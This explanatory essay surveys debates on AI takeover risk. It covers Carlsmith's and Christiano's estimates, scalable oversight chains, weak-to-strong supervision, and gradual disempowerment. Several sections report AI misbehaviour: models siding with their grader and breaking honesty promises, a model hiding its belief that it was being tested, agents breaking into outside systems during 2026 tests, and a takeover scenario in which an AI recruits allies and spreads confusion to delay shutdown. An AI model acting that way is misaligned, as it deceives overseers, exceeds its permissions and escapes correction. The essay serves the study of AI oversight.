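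Narayanan and Kapoor base their main objection on this difference between ability and power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast their view with the idea of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a later commentary, explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to treat a more capable model as a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a model gets.

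In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A hospital can let an AI suggest treatments but not order drugs, and a bank can limit the payments an AI makes. Such limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so is not particularly hard.

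They also doubt that AI can gain much power through argument or foresight. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test these predictions, and if an AI clearly beat the best teams at both, people would have less reason to rely on outside limits.

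External limits on an AI work only if people keep them in place. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that companies and countries are racing to build superhuman AI because they equate intelligence with power. A company that expects AI to bring it power is likely to give the AI the access it needs to do so. A bank that waits for a human signature will lose business to a rival whose AI can approve payments in a second. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the long path from development to use gives people many chances to intervene.

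Harm can also begin before deployment. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could become too capable for people to control. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems while companies were still testing them. The computer scientist interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) disputes that these incidents support predictions of doom.

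Gibbs reports Christiano's view that a powerful AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people, so it would not have to overcome every barrier by itself. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could spread confusion about whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company. It would need to persuade only enough people to delay a response.

Narayanan has since qualified his position. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because outside obstacles would remain. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. His qualification leaves open whether people could keep control during the fast transitions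 that worry Christiano most.

### Would competing AIs check one another?

Even a very capable AI might fail if others opposed it. LeCun expects discoveries in AI to spread quickly, so that no company or machine gains a lasting lead. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He argues that people have developed countermeasures to new technologies throughout history.

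This would work best if the AIs had different weaknesses and at least some had the intended aims. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating. Also, if making an AI safe reduces its abilities or takes an extra six months, careful developers will have to defend people with weaker systems than their reckless competitors use.

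AIs could balance one another's power without protecting people. European empires checked one another for centuries while they conquered other societies. A group of AIs with different aims might likewise find it easier to divide resources among themselves than to fight over what people want. Good feared in 1962 that rival machines would come into conflict, and such a conflict could also harm people who had no part in it.

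Carlsmith does not assume that AI would win every conflict. An AI could copy itself to many places, would not suffer from biological weapons and might be hard to threaten, since nobody would know where to strike back. But people would have advantages too, because the world's infrastructure serves human needs and they might respond to early failures. People might also end up sharing power with AIs they could not remove. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term aims would have reason to keep increasing its share.

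### How the estimate depends on each premise

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows what the overall estimate would be if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

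| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total so far | Final estimate if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
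| This grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result depends most on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people can stop a failure from growing. Carlsmith thought people might well recover from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Treating the first two premises as certain, which progress since 2021 makes more reasonable, would nearly double his original total to 9.9%, even if his view of alignment stayed the same. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

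Multiplying the probabilities of premises can give a result that is too high or too low. Someone who is reluctant to give any premise a very high probability will get a lower total by adding more steps. Six premises at 90% give 53%, while twelve give 28%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge the later ones. For example, if powerful systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite every effort to prevent it, a wider failure would probably look more likely than it does now. Some catastrophes could also happen without all six premises, so the product omits some of the risk.

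Carlsmith tried to correct for the number of steps by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave a result of about 5%. This is a weak check because he was already used to his first set of numbers. When he entered low and high values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

### Which premises divide people

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where opposing arguments diverge, using several language models to break statements by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. The study, first posted in December 2025, now covers 493 episodes from 2018 to 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then used the models to compare over 9,000 pairs of opposing arguments to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the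 speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: how one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed that human extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about how AI gets its aims and whether people could correct it in time. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists more often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as "emergence versus design".

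One of their comparisons is between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy likens it to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of errors for a century. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to fix errors as they appear. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This affects both the training premise and the premise that a machine would succeed.

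Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and the study covers only the reasons people give in public. But its finding matches an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which about two months of discussion between concerned experts and sceptical forecasters did little to narrow their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' estimate stayed at about 0.1%.

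### Published probabilities

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) recounts that Christiano used to expect AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In 2023 he put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of one within three years. He said the risk would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

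A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought that, at the current pace, there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built at full speed would have a more than 30% chance of taking over.

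Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. He had changed his mind partly because AI produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and partly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Both are evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but they don't show what aims a superintelligence would have.

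Hinton estimates a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but warns that such numbers are "all just gut feelings" (dig.watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers it realistic but unlikely that in 2027 people will pass a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He distinguishes that point from a visible takeover and from everyone's death.

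In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. A separate group estimated the chance that an inability to control AI in particular would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher, and the wording of the question evidently affected the answers.

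| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, at full speed | Three years | About 50% |
| Hinton | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | 5% |
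| Sceptical forecasters (median) | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | About 0.1% |

These forecasts concern different events, so they are not directly comparable. Someone who expects people to lose control but survive would give a high probability of takeover but a low one of extinction. Forecasts also depend on how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. Someone who accepts every premise of the takeover argument but expects slow progress could agree with Carlsmith about 2070 and reject Christiano's figure for next year.

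### What the probabilities rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack the support that other risk estimates have. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn each year, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from observed orbits and the laws of motion. But no machine has ever taken over a society, and no tested theory predicts when one would. The forecasts are therefore personal judgments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on them.

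Carlsmith shares many of these doubts about his own estimate, which moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. He also admits that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. But he thinks people cannot avoid judging the risk, because how they act on AI already amounts to a bet on how dangerous it is. For example, a government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is in practice treating it as small.

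The individual premises have better evidence than the overall conclusion. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people set them. It also found good theoretical reasons to expect power-seeking, but no public example of an AI seeking power because of misaligned aims. Later experiments can test how models behave when they could avoid oversight, but not yet whether a machine far more intelligent than people would defeat humanity, so estimates of that premise's probability still depend mainly on analogy and argument.

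## Can people use each generation of AI to oversee the next?

Under the main technical plan for keeping control, people would first align an AI only slightly more capable than themselves. That AI would help them align a more capable successor, which would help with the next, until the newest system was superintelligent. People would therefore not have to supervise a superintelligence unaided. The plan fails if a hidden fault passes from one generation to the next.

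### From iterated amplification to the plans of 2026

Training from human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this limit, called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to an AI model and combines its answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself. The person can use the improved model to help answer a harder question, and the cycle repeats.

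*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with the help of a model M. Each round trains M to imitate Amp(M). Suppose the first model can reliably analyze one page, and a person can combine its answers about ten pages. After one round the model can analyze ten pages by itself, and after five rounds 100,000. This works only if the question divides into parts and the model adds no errors. People can easily divide the work of summarizing a long report, but perhaps not the work of developing a new scientific idea.

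AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own searches, but the rules of each game determined who had won. Iterated amplification uses no outside score, so an early mistake can spread. Christiano and colleagues tested it on algorithmic problems, where researchers can check the answers. The 2020 overview describes a version with a safeguard, in which the person and the current model together inspect the new model during training.

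OpenAI adopted a related plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* said that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a very large scale and use it to align superintelligence. AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems and search them for bad behavior and suspicious internal activity. OpenAI would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests could detect them.

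OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left.

OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. In September 2026, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment and finding ways for people to stay involved in AI self-improvement. The researcher OpenAI planned in 2023 was meant to work on alignment. An automated AI researcher could also make AI more capable, so safety now depends partly on how the company divides its effort between alignment and capabilities.

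In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), discusses how to monitor models and pace self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's commentary (2026), Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but cannot make the transition safe alone. With *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, Anthropic began to publish how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. It also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

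### The odds of ten handovers

If each of ten handovers from one generation to the next has a 95% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to have a 95% chance, each handover would need a chance of about 99.5%. Nobody has measured the probability for any handover, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

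It is doubtful that the handovers would fail independently, because developers train successive models with similar methods and data, and each model would help to train the next. At one extreme, a single flaw in the method would cause every failure, so the handovers would either all succeed or all fail. The whole chain would then succeed 95% of the time, but if it failed, no generation would be sound enough to notice. At the opposite extreme, no chain would contain more than one failure, and the chance that every handover succeeds would be only 50%.

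Handovers may also get harder as the systems move further beyond human understanding. But a failure breaks the chain only if nobody catches and fixes it before the faulty system shapes its successor. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each succeeds 95% of the time, independently | 60% |
| The same, but one shared flaw causes every failure | 95% |
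| The same, but no two failures ever occur together | 50% |
| Success falls by two points each time, from 99% to 81% | 34% |
| Each succeeds 95% of the time, and people repair 80% of failures | 90% |
| The same, but only half of those repairs really work | 74% |

Taking smaller steps between generations improves the odds of complete success only if halving the size of a step cuts its risk by more than half, for example because people understand a small change much better than a large one. If the risk only halves, the odds stay about the same. Ten steps with a 5% risk of failure each have about a 60% chance of all succeeding, and so do twenty steps with a 2.5% risk each.

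Repair could raise the chance from 60% to 90%, but it depends on whether a weaker overseer can recognize a stronger system's failures.

### Can a weaker judge assess a stronger system?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a small program can verify a proof that no person could have written. Most advice can't be checked this way, so researchers have looked for ways to help a judge evaluate it.

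One method is debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though they could quote passages to the judge. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate did not consistently beat letting a weak AI judge answer alone when the judge already had all the information. Those cases are closer to the problem of superintelligence, where people could have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

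Joshua Engels and colleagues studied in 2025 how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had AI overseers play four games against stronger AI opponents, then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed with the best number of links. For a total gap of 400 Elo points (odds of 10 to 1 in chess), the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and 9% to 14% in the other three, which included finding a flaw planted in computer code. The games are simple, and real overseers could use more tools, but even the debate result is far below the 95% in the example of ten handovers.

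A weaker system can also act as a teacher. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its teacher and nearly matched GPT-3.5. It did worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, closing only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's full ability. The result on preferences matters more for oversight because judging what people want is a large part of alignment.

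*EnsemW2S* (2024) describes an improvement that combines several weak supervisors trained only on examples of human-level difficulty. The stronger model they supervised then did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Like a majority vote, this method helps most when the supervisors make different mistakes.

All these experiments used problems with known answers. Superhuman work may not have known answers, which would make it hard for developers to tell when their judges had stopped being reliable.

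### Models that side with their grader

Training can give a model unintended aims. One, which researchers call reward-seeking, is to get high scores from the grader, usually an automatic system. A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one with the intended aims as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these were reversed.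 Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend was similar in tests of harmless programming habits, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, its behavior changed comparatively little during training.

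In another experiment, the team compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the altered version's by 86.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would remove the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as high as one that shares the developers' aims. They expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more of this kind of training and as models learn more about their own situation.

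The late version was also honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty would earn a reward. A good grader can therefore produce good behavior as long as it is present and judges correctly. The danger for the chain comes later, when a system does work that its overseers cannot grade well. An automated alignment researcher of this type might produce safety research that looks convincing rather than research that is correct. Each generation could acquire the same fault from the same kind of training, and a failed chain is hardest to repair when its generations share a flaw.

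### Reading a model's internal activity

If people can't tell the two kinds of model apart by their behavior, they might be able to by their internal activity. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, from which interpretability researchers try to work out what a model represents and why it acts as it does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns these numbers into ordinary language. It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have contained. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which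 the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so a description can be useful to the second copy and still mislead a person. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Building the tool from the model it examines helps the chain because the tool's abilities can grow with the model's, but the tool may also share some of the model's faults.

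*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and the company needed help with current safety problems, so the team now favors work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

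Anthropic's tools can already help investigators find out why a model misbehaved, and some of the monitors the company runs daily rely on translating a model's internal activity into text. But Anthropic's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The team cannot yet use them to certify that a model has the intended aims, which a safe handover would require.

Another reason for urgency, according to Lindsey, is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor leading models are weakening, some faster than expected.

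### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic's Claude models also entered real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet in a separate AISI test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

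### Are people catching failures in time?

These incidents support two opposing readings. The hopeful reading is that people are finding failures while they can still correct the systems responsible. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. AISI paused its riskiest security tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic strengthened its containment and monitoring and planned an independent review with METR.

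On the other reading, oversight is falling behind. OpenAI's monitor could have raised the alarm, but it was not running. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable", so investigators already depend on AI overseers they cannot fully trust. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a system. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies tightened security quickly but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

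The hopeful reading is well supported for security, because the repairs were specific and monitoring would probably have stopped at least the largest break-in. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has corrected the models' aims. Stronger barriers can contain an agent that is willing to do harm, but they do not make it a trustworthy overseer of its successor. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behavior to its causes in training and check whether a developer's fix would reliably remove those causes.

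The incidents are also weak evidence of how many failures people miss. Hundreds of agents attacking another company are hard to overlook, but a model that gives slightly biased advice about training its successor might leave no obvious trace. Developers could estimate the miss rate by planting known faults in test models and counting how many their overseers find, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. If overseers still found a high share of these faults as the models became more capable, that would support the hopeful reading.

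Investigations and repairs also have to be finished before the next generation is trained. AISI needed about two months to fix its testing environment, and METR warns that fully investigating one incident could take weeks or months. If a company trains its next model before such work is done, it may build on a system whose faults nobody yet understands.

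## Could people survive and still lose their say?

Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, people could gradually lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments. They might also deliberately hand that influence to an AI they expected to rule better. Either way, humanity could survive and even grow rich while AIs made the important decisions.

### Why institutions serve people

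*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

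In the United States, pay for human work has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, so workers could move to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. If AI could do nearly all mental work, workers would have few such tasks left to move to. They would no longer receive most of the income, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

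The change can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has less reason to train as a radiologist. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire and more reason to buy AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first can lead to the second. If people's incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of the economy would fall by 98%. If land prices also rose a hundredfold, they could afford only a fiftieth as much land as before.

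Culture depends on people too, and this has usually limited beliefs that harm the people who hold them. The Shakers, a Christian group whose members gave up sex, once numbered several thousand and have almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit, because AI systems could keep producing and spreading an idea however badly its human followers fared.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

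Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 from people's wages and spending, and $20 from companies. If a quarter of the population stops working and buying in protest, the government loses at least $20. Later, AI companies pay $95 and citizens pay $5, so the same protest costs the government $1.25. By then most citizens also live on government payments, so officials could end the protest by withholding them.

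Governments also need people to defend them. In 1986, many Filipino soldiers refused to attack crowds protesting against President Ferdinand Marcos, who soon fled the country. Machines that obeyed whoever commanded them would not refuse, and AI surveillance might identify the organizers before a protest began. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the result would risk much less than it would today.

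Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states can afford to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries after earning enormous sums from it, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to run its hospitals, offices and army, so it is not an example of a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

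Retired people are another partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and under governments that need those workers. Nobody knows how much votes would protect people if the whole population did little paid work.

### How one loss leads to another

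People usually expect the state to correct the market, and public opinion to correct the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence these three have on each other can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape smoking laws and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to weaken rules that protect human jobs, which would make them even wealthier.

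A remedy for one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages. But people then depend on the government for nearly everything, while it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the whole process.

They think losing influence could end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. That figure is his personal judgment, and extinction would require much more than a loss of influence. Rich societies spend money on many people and animals that have no power over them, and human survival might cost a very small share of a much larger economy.

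### Owners, voters and loyal AIs

One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. AI systems cannot legally own property or vote, and becoming more productive would not change that. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership does not preserve power through rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to the entrepreneurs who built the new industries.

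The aristocrats, however, lost their power to other people, and many stayed rich for generations. Their history shows that people can lose influence and keep their wealth, but it is weak evidence about whether shareholders could dismiss an AI manager. Shareholders might have the legal right to do so and never use it, because every rival with a human manager earns less. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) similarly argues that each decision to delegate can be sensible, while together these decisions separate formal authority from effective control. And ownership would protect only owners, while most people have few shares and live mainly on their wages.

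Aligned AI could also help people defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI "delegates" that would represent each person's interests and keep pace with other AIs. A delegate could read a 3,000-page bill, tell its user how the bill would affect them, and join with millions of other delegates to oppose it.

An AI that serves its user faithfully does not solve problems caused by competition between users. If every fishing crew has a perfect adviser, each adviser may correctly say that its own crew will gain by catching more, and the fish will still run out. Advisers help only if they can negotiate an agreement and enforce it. They might be much better at that than people are, since they could compare millions of preferences in minutes. But companies and governments would also have AI advisers, probably better ones than individuals have. Whether alignment prevents gradual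 disempowerment therefore depends largely on whether AI eases cooperation faster than it intensifies competition.

Others expect people to act once they notice what is happening, but the early signs may be encouraging. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first because AI makes workers more productive at the tasks it cannot yet do. They collapse only when few such tasks are left. Voters would be deciding whether to restrict AI while their pay was rising. To give earlier warning, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard laws are for people to understand.

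A country that kept human workers and officials might fall behind others. If doing so slowed its growth by two percentage points a year, its economy after 35 years would be about half the size it could have been. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least influence, so they see national limits on AI mainly as a way to gain time.

### Would people put up with it?

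In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that such scenarios leave out too much of how societies work. He focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He says both describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it. He adds that they treat people as onlookers, although workers, voters and movements have often fought over new technology.

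Jedlička names several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation:** people act on what they believe is happening. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will take all the jobs could cause unrest before it takes many.
- **Mobilization:** people who lose work or status may organize against AI, while people whose income depends on it organize in its defense.
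- **Lock-in:** early choices can be hard to undo. Britain settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and later builders had to follow.
- **Differences between countries:** the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds.
- **Personal reactions:** some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resist anything that seems to threaten their freedom.

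He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, perhaps before anyone has built it.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he accepts that the direct effect of their revolt was often short-lived. He also mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, people have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička's point about interpretation matters here because people who expect to lose their bargaining power may use it while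 they still have it.

### Handing over on purpose

Some people expect a quicker and more deliberate change, in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. Critics call support for this "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the science writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He did not want permanent rule by AI, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the hopeful version would leave people as comfortable dependents. She asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

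Supporters of handing decisions to AI start from ordinary delegation. Mills (2026) reports their argument in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Once self-driving cars are clearly safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI later becomes better at preventing disasters and curing disease, people could die because it wasn't allowed to decide, and supporters consider such a refusal irrational or even unethical. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by Teslo, goes further. He would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

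Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five forms of handover that are under discussion, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "God". He would rather see billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

A few writers would accept a future without humans, a view known as successionism. Unlike handoverism, it does not require people to survive. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that humanity's purpose may be to create its successors. Elon Musk has called people a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.

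It is unclear how many people in AI support a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports one, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. That estimate is informal and may mix people who want a handover with people who merely expect one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, stressed this difference in a lecture at Harvard. He said the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take charge, which people hold because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

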